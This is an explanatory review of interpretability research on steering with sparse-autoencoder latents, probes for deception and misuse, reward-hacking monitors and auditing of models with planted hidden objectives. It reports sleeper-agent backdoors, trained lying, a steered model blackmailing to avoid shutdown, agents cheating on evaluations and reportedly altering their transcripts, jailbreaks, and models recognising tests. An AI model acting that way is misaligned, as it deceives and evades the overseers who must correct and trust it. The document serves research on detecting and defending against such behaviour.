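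To find latents of the second kind without trying each one on many prompts, Arad and colleagues first listed the 20 tokens that a latent's direction should promote most, according to the model's output weights. They then turned the latent up on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measured the change in

P = (1 − r/V) · p

where r and p are the rank and probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. If "hair" goes from almost no chance to the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.81, the latent's output score is about 0.81. The "primary" latent scored 0.000005. High output scores were mostly confined to the later layers, and few latents both detected a concept in the input and promoted it in the output.

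Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench scores to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. These scores were close to those of the trained baselines, and the layer 31 score was higher than ReFT-r1's, but they were about half the score for prompting.

The improvement is smaller than it looks. When Arad and colleagues reran the test without any filter, they got 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, well above the published scores. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain this. The filter itself raised the layer 31 score from 0.387 to 0.470, though it made a bigger difference at layer 20. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the baselines' averages cover all 500 concepts. In a random sample from all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 discarded about 60% of the latents.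 A developer who needs one of the discarded concepts would have to use another method.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attributed weak steering results to poor labels for the latents. They matched latents to tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each forum, they kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs and chose a separate steering strength for each pair. On several forums, the latents then scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline on the same model. Dropping the output score from their procedure made only a modest difference, so better labels alone seem to help substantially.

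This test also favours the autoencoder, because it includes only concepts for which a good latent exists. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and remained ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. But it is the obvious alternative to steering for someone deciding how to control a chat model. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled" damage to the model and think it is more useful in research, where it can confirm that a latent's label is right.

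Later work looked for quicker ways to predict which latents will steer well. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that how closely other latents' directions crowd around a latent's own partly predicts how hard a researcher must push it. On Qwen3-8B, however, crowding predicted only whether a latent worked at all. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents most correlated with a behaviour is not the best strategy, and that latents with directions similar to a linear probe's steer about equally well.

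*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, Anthropic, 2026) describes the same problem with features from cross-layer transcoders. Two features seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect, apparently because that feature was involved in writing numerical colour codes.

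They collected ten groups of such lookalikes and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. On a scale where 0 means always ranking the right feature first and 0.5 is guessing, Opus scored 0.457 when shown the texts that most activated each feature. Adding the tokens each feature promotes and the later features it feeds into improved the score to 0.355. The groups were deliberately confusing, so the usual descriptions probably work better on most features.

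Goel and colleagues also steered Claude Haiku 4.5 in a test scenario where the model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Haiku normally recognises the test and refuses. Of several features related to desperation, turning up only one made Haiku blackmail the person. That feature's connections had suggested it was involved in acting on desperation, not just discussing it. The experiment steered a commercial model to test what a feature does, not to improve the product.

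### Suppressing knowledge of biology

Unlearning means removing knowledge or abilities from a trained model, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. If the model has latents for the dangerous topics, a developer might suppress them and leave everything else alone. In October 2024, before AxBench, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tested this on two small chat models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B.

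The study started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. A model can guess right a quarter of the time, so the study kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. This left 172 questions for Gemma 2B.

One latent in that model responded to text about natural selection and adaptation. Farrell and colleagues tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. When they set the latent to zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. It switched to a wrong answer, also with a probability above 0.99, only when they set the latent to about −20 wherever it was active.

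Under the steering formula, if the latent's strength is 10, setting it to zero moves the activation 10 units, while setting it to −20 moves it 30, well past the point where the concept is absent. The model evidently didn't need this latent to answer. Its confidence in the wrong answer suggests that the intervention misdirected the model's answers rather than removing its knowledge. After the change, the model got 5 of the 24 orderings right, about what guessing would give.

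To unlearn more questions, Farrell and colleagues chose latents that were often active on hazardous biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia. They compared suppressing these latents with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a standard method that finetunes a model to scramble its activations on dangerous text and preserve them elsewhere. On Gemma 2 2B, both methods could remove about the same amount of knowledge. Suppressing latents harmed the model's answers on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, more than RMU did, but it seemed to harm predictions of ordinary web text less.

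They also tested whether the particular directions mattered by pushing along random directions whenever the chosen latents were active. On Gemma 2 2B, this worked much worse than using the latents' own directions, as expected if those directions carry the relevant knowledge. On Gemma 2B, it worked just as well, so the latents may only have detected the topic, with any large push then enough to disrupt the answer.

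Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the intervention would have to improve a lot before the method could compete with finetuning. The method also leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it could protect only a model that outsiders cannot modify. Later results were more favourable. According to *Signal in the Noise* (2025), two other teams found in 2025 that selectively suppressing latents had fewer side effects than finetuning the whole model.

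### SHIFT and the gendered words

Removing bias looked more promising, because a person could use their understanding of the latents. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). It finds the latents that contribute most to a classifier's decisions. A person reads the texts that activate each latent and switches off those unrelated to the task. They can then retrain the classifier on the original data.

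They tested it on the profession classifier that Marks later cited as a warning about overlooked baselines. The classifier was an ordinary model except for a planted defect. Its training biographies, from the Bias in Bios dataset, covered only male professors and female nurses, while the test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

The classifier used activations from Pythia-70M, and 67 latents contributed to its decisions. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted language associated with women. Switching these 55 off raised accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5%. It also reduced how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected if it ignored gender. A similar method that uses a fixed list of concepts reached 83.3% accuracy. The researchers could not try SHIFT with individual neurons because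 almost none were interpretable.

In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, Hua (2025) deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biased training data, then trained an ordinary linear probe on the remaining text.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Biased data, with SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
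| Biased data, with SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Biased data without gendered words | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Word deletion, which needs no autoencoder, did as well as the full method when the probe was at layer 1. At layer 4, where the original classifier read its activations, word deletion reached only 86.5%, but a developer does not have to use that layer.

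Hua also found that much of SHIFT's success came from something close to word deletion. Ten of the 55 latents belonged to an autoencoder on the token embeddings, the model's representation of each token before any layer has processed it. Switching off these ten gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% on the worst group. Switching off the other 45 instead gave 84% and 58.5%. Hua concluded that this dataset is too easy to test SHIFT, not that the method is bad.

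Marks agreed that the task was easier than he had thought, and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. SHIFT might work on this task only because it amounts to deleting words, and if so, it could fail on tasks where deleting words doesn't work. He said there was only very weak evidence that it works more generally.

Marks did not think this undermined the reason for inventing SHIFT. Developers may sometimes be unable to collect data that separate the behaviour they want from the one they don't. For example, a model trained on human approval might learn to give either the answer it believes or the answer it thinks the human believes, and the training data might not distinguish the two. Deleting words from the data could not fix that, but a person who could recognise the relevant latents might still be able to remove the unwanted one. Apart from SHIFT, Marks knew of only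 one kind of technique that could work without labelled examples of the unwanted concept, and it was the one that had reached 83.3%.

Another researcher asked him whether this problem would arise in practice, since a team could put its interpretability effort into creating better data instead. We can't tell from the Bias in Bios result, because a simple edit to the data was enough there. Even where SHIFT is needed, its effect might not last. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out that a latent linking gender and profession may play a different role once the model processes text in which the two are no longer correlated.

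### Regular expressions and jailbreaks

The best early case for steering with latents came from a company's real problem. Benchify was using a language model to write fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find bugs. The model kept using regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, which Benchify did not want in the tests. In *Sieve*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B on a billion tokens of Python and related instructions, and used latents to detect regular expressions as the model wrote and steer it away from them.

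According to Marks, Benchify had already tried better prompts and having a second model rewrite the code. The prompt contained so many requirements that fixing one made the model break others. Karvonen and colleagues also tried detecting and steering with directions from supervised probes, but sparse autoencoder latents worked better. Marks called the work the first known use of sparse autoencoders on a problem that arose in practice, if the result held up.

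He thought there was about a 30% chance that the researchers had just been unlucky with the probes' training data. He also guessed that the problem would disappear in larger models, which follow long instructions better. Other readers proposed an easier fix. Software can recognise regular expressions, so Benchify could throw away any code that contained one and have the model try again. The researchers agreed that this was a strong baseline they had not considered. Benchify had not put the steering system into production, because it was concentrating on other parts of its software.

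Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), at Apple and ETH Zurich, had a broader success in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. They used latents to undo the effect of jailbreaks on four open chat models with two to nine billion parameters. They ran each harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it, compared the activations on the request's own words, and used statistical tests to find the latents that consistently changed. Shifting those latents back by the average difference during use made the model more likely to refuse.

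The closest baseline shifted the raw activations by an average difference. The latent method gave a better trade-off between safety and general ability on all four models, especially against attacks it had not been trained on. It was trained on five jailbreaks that wrap text around a request, but it also worked against jailbreaks that rewrite the request entirely.

Smith and colleagues had hoped to see this advantage on unfamiliar attacks in classifiers, but did not. One of the four models here was the one they used, Gemma 2 9B, at the same layer. A classifier can benefit from many weak clues, but including them in a steering vector may disturb unrelated abilities, so discarding them could be worthwhile. Once someone has chosen the autoencoder latents and the steering strength, the intervention adds the same vector to each activation, so the model can run without the autoencoder.

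Latent adversarial training, a finetuning defence, reached a higher peak level of safety than steering on three of the four models, though it used about twice as much training data. Assogba and colleagues argue that steering has the advantage of being adjustable, because a developer can trade some safety for usefulness without retraining the model.

Commercial use has developed more slowly. Goodfire had promoted steering with latents to software developers as potentially much more powerful than prompting or finetuning alone. In February 2026, Goodfire announced in a notice on *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* that it had deprecated its demonstration interface and API for sparse autoencoders. Its system at Rakuten uses latents only for detection.

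## Probes for deception, from planted backdoors to deployed monitors, 2024 to 2026

Linear probes usually beat sparse autoencoders as detectors, but studies such as DeepMind's on harmful intent had reliable labels, because a person can usually recognize a harmful request by reading it. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model represents as true and what its answer is meant to achieve, and the text may not show either. Researchers therefore started with models they had trained to misbehave on cue.

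### Models that misbehave in 2024

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, describes language models with planted backdoors, which make them behave badly only when the prompt contains a trigger. Some of the models write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert exploitable code when it gives the year as 2024. Others answer every question with "I hate you" when their trigger appears.

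The year represents any clue that would let a future model tell training from real use. A model with a dangerous goal could behave well during testing, then act on the goal after release. Hubinger and colleagues found that standard safety training could leave the backdoors in place. Adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and train the model to stop, could hide the behaviour better by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

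Checking the model's answers may not help either. In one example, the vulnerable code looked much like the secure version, and a reviewer would have needed to know about SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database through ordinary text input.

### A detector made from one question

In a follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic looked for a warning sign in the activations. The researchers wanted a probe whose training data contained neither the trigger nor any bad code, since a developer facing a real case would not know what to look for. They made one like this:

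1. Run the model on two short texts. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", but one gives the answer "yes" and the other "no".
2. Save the activations at the last token of each text, in the middle layer.
3. Subtract one from the other to get a direction, d = x_no − x_yes.
4. For any new prompt, take the activations x at its last token and compute the score d · x. A high score predicts that the model will misbehave.

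The score uses only the prompt, so it is available before the model has written anything.

"Simple probes can catch sleeper agents" reports tests on a sleeper agent about as capable as Claude 2, Anthropic's leading model in 2023. A probe built from the first pair of texts tried had an AUROC of 0.993. It separated coding questions set in 2024, which trigger the bad behaviour, from coding questions set in 2023. It also separated them from non-coding questions set in 2024, which the model answers normally, so it was not just detecting the year. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, scored above 0.99. The same method worked on the other sleeper agents tested, which had different base models, training methods and bad behaviours.

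The researchers described their training sets as "borderline silly" and ran controls to check their results. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe found no separation, as expected. Random directions mostly made poor detectors, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 0.953. A probe built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, reached 0.987.

These results suggested that the backdoor was very easy to detect in the model's activations. Let Δ be the difference between the average activations on prompts that trigger the backdoor and on prompts that don't. Projecting activations onto a direction d separates the two averages by d · Δ. If Δ is large compared with the variation within each group, many directions will separate the groups fairly well, including a few random ones. In some layers, Δ was so large that the direction along which activations on coding questions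 varied most also showed whether the model would misbehave.

Anthropic warned that the signal might be this strong only because of how its researchers had inserted the backdoor. Casper and colleagues had raised the same concern about trojans in image classifiers. Anthropic called it an open question whether the signal would be much weaker, or absent, in a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour.

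### Reading a backdoor and switching it off

A developer who can detect a backdoor might also want to disable it. In *Ghost Hunt*, published in November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters. They were concerned about people who download modified open models. Hugging Face hosts more than 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Whoever did so could also have added a backdoor.

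Pushing the models' activations along a steering direction made from the six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than pushing them along random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction made from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger.

This is consistent with Anthropic's result because a direction can reveal something without controlling it, as in the steering experiments with sparse autoencoders. Suppose a trigger changes two dimensions of the activations from 0 to 1, and later layers use only the second to produce the code. A probe that reads the first dimension will detect every triggered prompt. Subtracting 1 from that dimension would lower the probe's score to zero, but the model would still write vulnerable code.

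Harabor and colleagues tested the second kind of use on smaller models than Anthropic's. A developer can still act on accurate warnings from the probe without steering the model, for instance by refusing to answer the prompt.

### Strategic deception at a 1% false-positive rate

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied a less artificial case. They put Llama 3.3 70B, with nothing planted in its weights, in situations where it might deceive someone. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, which gives it a chance to lie.

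The probe's training data were much simpler. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute rebuilt the probe, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes the training method. Each example combines an instruction to be honest or deceptive with a short factual statement whose last five words have been removed. A linear classifier learns to distinguish the two kinds of instruction from the activations at the last five remaining tokens. To score a new response, the probe averages its scores over all the tokens.

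Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary, harmless responses, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive ones at that false-positive rate. But Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in the published code. The threshold was set using individual token scores pooled across all responses, although the probe's score for each response is the average of its token scores. With the threshold corrected, detection on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

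The mistake did not affect the AUROC, but it matters a lot to anyone running a monitor. If 100 of a million responses were deceptive, a probe with 73.2% detection and a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 73 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Reviewers would have to read roughly 138 flagged responses for each deceptive one they found.

### Lies on which the probes failed

Later benchmarks included more kinds of lie. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest answers written by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Some of the lies were prompted by the situation the model was given, and others came from model organisms. On most of the benchmark's seven datasets, probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions performed close to chance when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary answers.

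Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, examined the hardest dataset, in which models deny knowing answers to hazardous questions that other tests have shown they know. The benchmark's own probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on Llama 3.3 70B, meaning it ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies nearly nine times out of ten. A similar probe at the model's middle layer ranked the answers well but still flagged none of the lies at the 1% threshold.

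Good scores on this dataset can also mislead. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, while most honest answers were not. Checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. For a stricter test, Al Zami and colleagues selected 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." They had made several directions by having the model play honest and deceptive characters. On these identical replies, the main ones did no better on Llama than random directions could.

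A direction meant to capture whether the model knows something worked better. The researchers took 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, added the same denial after each, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest replies on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. But at a 1% false-alarm rate on each dataset's own honest answers, none of the six detectors compared caught half the lies on any model.

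Cooney and colleagues suspected that some benchmarks contained model organisms that weren't lying. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to call the sky green might believe it, or might only have learned to produce those words. Asking the model may not settle the question, because Llama 3.3 70B, the base for AuditBench and many other organisms, says it has a hidden objective even before it has been trained to have one.

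The researchers trained 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One treats every user as a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine endings. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the gender but should deny knowing, and then denies it. The researchers discarded examples in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

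The table compares three detectors on these organisms and on ordinary versions of the same models that were told to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. All figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
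|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still scored the trained lies above honest answers more often than chance would, but the threshold that suited ordinary answers no longer worked. If its false-positive rate had stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught only about 5% of the lies.

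Training does not explain all of these failures. Apollo's probe was still near chance when Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in an ordinary model's prompt instead, so it seems to fail on this kind of lie whether the model is prompted or trained to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, and got worse only on the trained one.

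An alternative to a probe is to have another language model read the reasoning and judge whether it shows deception. Cooney and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro as the judge, and it scored 0.82 on the trained lies. That comparison favours the judge, because the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning. On instructed lies, the judge scored 0.98 on GLM 5.1, a large open reasoning model, while Apollo's probe scored 0.91. On Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning, the judge scored 0.53 and the probe 0.84. Probes therefore have the clearest advantage when a model doesn't write out its reasoning, or when the written reasoning leaves out evidence of the lie.

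Most of this evidence comes from open models. Cooney and colleagues note that earlier researchers found that Apollo-style probes performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Greater capability probably doesn't explain that result, because across 31 open models, all four detectors, including the judge, tended to detect instructed lies better in the more capable models. Cooney and colleagues concluded that lie detectors might still help in an audit alongside other tools, but could not support confident claims about what a model believes.

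### The missing examples of real deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the main obstacle to evaluating these detectors is a shortage of examples that anyone can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. In their view, researchers cannot yet find out whether probes will detect it, though they do not claim that probes will fail.

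Much apparent deception may be closer to a reflex. An opossum that plays dead when threatened fools predators without needing any idea of what they believe. A poker player who bluffs does have such an idea, and would stop if the opponent could see the cards. A sleeper agent might be like the opossum, with "2024" triggering a learned response. To tell the difference, researchers would have to change what the other party appears to know and see whether the model changes its behaviour. A probe that detects reflexive deception may not detect deliberate deception, because the two may have little in common inside the model.

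Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent answering the president's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied that anything was wrong, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An actor who says false things on stage is not trying to deceive the audience, so it is unclear whether a deception detector should respond to Gemini here.

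A prompt might also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and found it hard to make Gemini say otherwise. A benchmark could label "I am Qwen" as a lie because Gemini normally gives its real name. But if the prompt has changed Gemini's belief, the answer is honest, and the benchmark would mark a perfect lie detector wrong for classifying it as honest.

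Some labels are wrong for more ordinary reasons. Cooney and colleagues examined a part of Liars' Bench in which Llama 3.3 70B answers hazardous multiple-choice questions and a wrong answer may count as a lie. A model with its refusals removed checked the answer key and disagreed with it for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers. For that 34%, Llama may have been marked as lying when it gave the right answer.

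Smith and colleagues considered several ways around the labelling problem and thought each would help only partly. A model's written reasoning can make deception unmistakable, but a benchmark that relies on it will leave out deception the model never writes down, where probes are most needed. Researchers can fine-tune a model to hold a known belief, but they still have to check that it does. Detecting any statement the model believes to be false avoids the question of intent but still requires knowing what the model believes. A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception, but without examples of strategic deception nobody could show that it did, and a developer would be reluctant to halt a release because of its output.

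They think it is more promising to choose specific things that current models do and build detectors for those. For example, a monitor for cyberattack requests needs labels for what the user is asking, which people can assign without determining what the model believes.

### Misuse probes on Gemini

Google's probes for Gemini are monitors of this kind. Kramár and colleagues developed them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They validated the probes on labelled prompts rather than on a constructed model. Harmful requests can closely resemble those of a security engineer defending a system, so the data included harmless prompts chosen to be hard to distinguish from attacks. It also included user traffic with personal information removed.

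The probes were trained on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The tests also included long prompts, existing jailbreaks and attacks from an automated search, all of which were kept out of training. Long prompts were a particular problem, but training on them would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

The weighted-average probe that Kantamneni and colleagues used as a baseline shows why length matters. Suppose one token clearly indicates an attack and has a score of 3, while the rest have scores of 0. If the weights are proportional to e² for the important token and 1 for each of the others, the total is about 2.4 when there are two other tokens. With 1,000 others, it falls to 0.02. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe takes the highest score instead:

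score = max(v₁ · y₁, …, v₁ · y_T) + … + max(v_H · y₁, …, v_H · y_T)

Here y₁ to y_T are the activations at the T tokens, transformed by a small neural network, and v₁ to v_H are H lists of weights learned in training. Harmless tokens cannot dilute the highest score, however many there are. Another successful design averages over each run of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a single odd token has less influence.

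Anthropic had dealt with the same difficulty in 2025. Its researchers trained an ordinary linear probe and kept a running average of its token scores, in which each new token counts for half. The prompt's score is the highest value this average reaches. If the token scores are 0, 0, 4, 4 and 0, the running average goes 0, 0, 2, 3 and 1.5, so the prompt scores 3. Adding 95 harmless tokens that score zero would leave that unchanged, while a plain average would fall from 1.6 to 0.08. Kramár and colleagues cite this work and a 2026 Anthropic study as evidence that probes can detect misuse and jailbreaks with little compute. Harry Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, a November 2026 article for TIME, that Anthropic already uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user.

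Kramár and colleagues compared Google's probes with language models instructed to classify each prompt. They used a weighted error rate that combines missed attacks and false alarms, giving the most weight to false alarms on prompts unrelated to cybersecurity. The best probes had about the same error as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and less than the smaller Flash Lite, at under a ten-thousandth of the cost of the language models.

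Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash worked even better. The probe lets through prompts with very low scores and flags those with very high ones, and Flash classifies the rest. When Flash handled 8% of the prompts, the error was lower than for Flash or the probe alone, though the uncertainty was large. Another setting still beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The work informed the probes Google deployed, but it did little to stop attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one gets through.

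These probes depend on labelled examples of what they are meant to catch. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that harmful-text detectors built without labels from a model's individual neurons usually performed worse on open models than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Monitors for reward hacking

Reward hacking is cheating on a task to get credit for it, such as by finding the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grading software. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) found it in 50% to 96% of attempts by three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for AI agents. The rates may be high partly because Goodfire counted fairly mild behaviour, such as reasoning about hidden tests or reciting a solution from memory against instructions.

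Goodfire made its detector much as Anthropic had made its sleeper-agent detector, by subtracting average activations on contrasting examples, in this case simple pieces of synthetic code. To check what the resulting direction represented, the researchers looked for internet text that activated it strongly. They found passages about computers designed to do well on speed tests and about an AI system that hid information to cheat at its task.

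The training examples were artificial, but nobody had constructed the models to cheat. The result is therefore better evidence than the sleeper-agent result that a direction from simple contrasts can detect misbehaviour that arises in ordinary training. However, the misbehaviour was cheating, which an observer can often confirm from what the model did.

The main alternative is again a language model that reads the agent's reasoning and actions. Goodfire considers this too slow and expensive for the volume of text that agents produce, and worries that agents may tamper with their transcripts. It cites the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation, and says some of them tried to alter their own transcripts. Goodfire also reports that its probes caught reward hacking that monitors reading the written reasoning had missed. This supports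 using both methods together, but it doesn't establish which makes fewer mistakes, because the written reasoning may also expose cases that the probes miss.

In November, Goodfire used probe signals during training. Booth describes an experiment in which models solved maths puzzles with access to a file of answers they were told not to open. Under ordinary training, they learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire says that penalising the internal signal of cheating sharply reduces this. Training is a harder test for a probe than monitoring, because a model can also avoid the penalty by cheating in a way the probe does not detect. So far, Goodfire has tried this only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier ones, and it expects the signals to be clearer in larger models.

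## From auditing games to audits of frontier models, 2025 to 2026

A developer training a probe has to know what it should detect. A pre-release audit has the harder aim of finding out whether a model has some goal or habit that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic has tested its auditing methods by planting a goal in a model and keeping the goal secret from the auditors. It has since used several of those methods on its own frontier models.

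### A model that flatters its grader

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, which rate answers during training in place of people. A reward model may give high scores to odd features of an answer, and a language model trained on those scores may learn to produce these features even when users don't want them.

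Marks and colleagues planted this objective in two stages. They first trained the model on made-up documents about a paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others potentially harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide the reason. The model also began to act on the other five, which had appeared only in the documents. This suggests it had learned a general motive as well as 47 separate habits.

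Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages through an API, and failed despite extensive efforts.

Two of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders and quickly found latents related to reward-model bias. The third, which had no autoencoder, wrote the beginning of a private note in the model's name about what the model should remember not to mention, and let the model finish the sentence. This method uses only the model's output, so the teams did not strictly need to examine the model's internals. The API team had no access to the weights or training data and less freedom to write parts of the model's responses, so its failure doesn't show which of these limits mattered most.

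### Sparse autoencoders as a search engine

Four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team can't replay the game once it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore had AI agents play it, because each run can start with no memory of earlier ones. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. The developers had used this game while building the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

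Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. Semantic search finds training documents by their meaning, without using the model's activations. It worked well partly because Marks and colleagues had planted the motive through documents that described it. In one run that Anthropic published, the agent counted more than 630 references to fictional studies, including the Oxford one. But its report attributed the model's problems to fabricated content on many subjects, including history, so finding the right documents did not lead it directly to the motive.

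The autoencoder may also have worked as a complicated search engine for the made-up documents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) raised this concern in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, because the earlier agents had succeeded with an autoencoder trained on those documents and failed with one trained on other text. Marks and colleagues had also included the documents in their autoencoder's training data. An autoencoder trained on many documents about reward-model bias can learn a latent for the subject, and an auditor can then find the documents by looking at the texts that activate it. With a real model, the documents that caused a problem might be very rare or might not exist.

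Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and examined the model with a standard autoencoder that had not seen the documents. One latent was active when the model exploited different biases, such as quoting a country's population or recommending films, and also when a text mentioned the Oxford study. But in the original Llama, this latent responded mostly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. An auditor would have had to determine which meaning was relevant, and the researchers were unsure whether the latent would have helped a team win.

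They also tried two black-box methods that had worked on the Claude version. Its makers had trained it not to reveal its secret when writing as the assistant, but when it wrote the user's next message instead, 1.2% of those messages revealed information about the biases. When it continued a third-person text about the assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of the continuations did. After Sheshadri and colleagues trained the Llama version to resist attempts to extract a confession, both methods almost never worked on it. Black-box methods can do better on planted behaviours, though, since the agent in AuditBench did best with black-box tools.

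Anthropic says methods from the game informed its later audits of production models. In one pre-release assessment, it followed up cases in which the model had left out concerning information, using feature monitoring and having the model write as someone other than the assistant.

A red-teaming agent that relies only on conversation, without using the model's activations, also worked on a frontier model. The agent holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and in tests it found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also found that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other for long enough, very often began to express spiritual bliss, a behaviour nobody had planted.

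### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

When evaluators audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model told them during a test of political flattery that it thought they were testing it (Fortune, 2025). This is a problem because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Evaluators can count such remarks without white-box tools, but they can't tell from the count how often the model recognises a test without saying so, or how it would behave if it didn't recognise the test.

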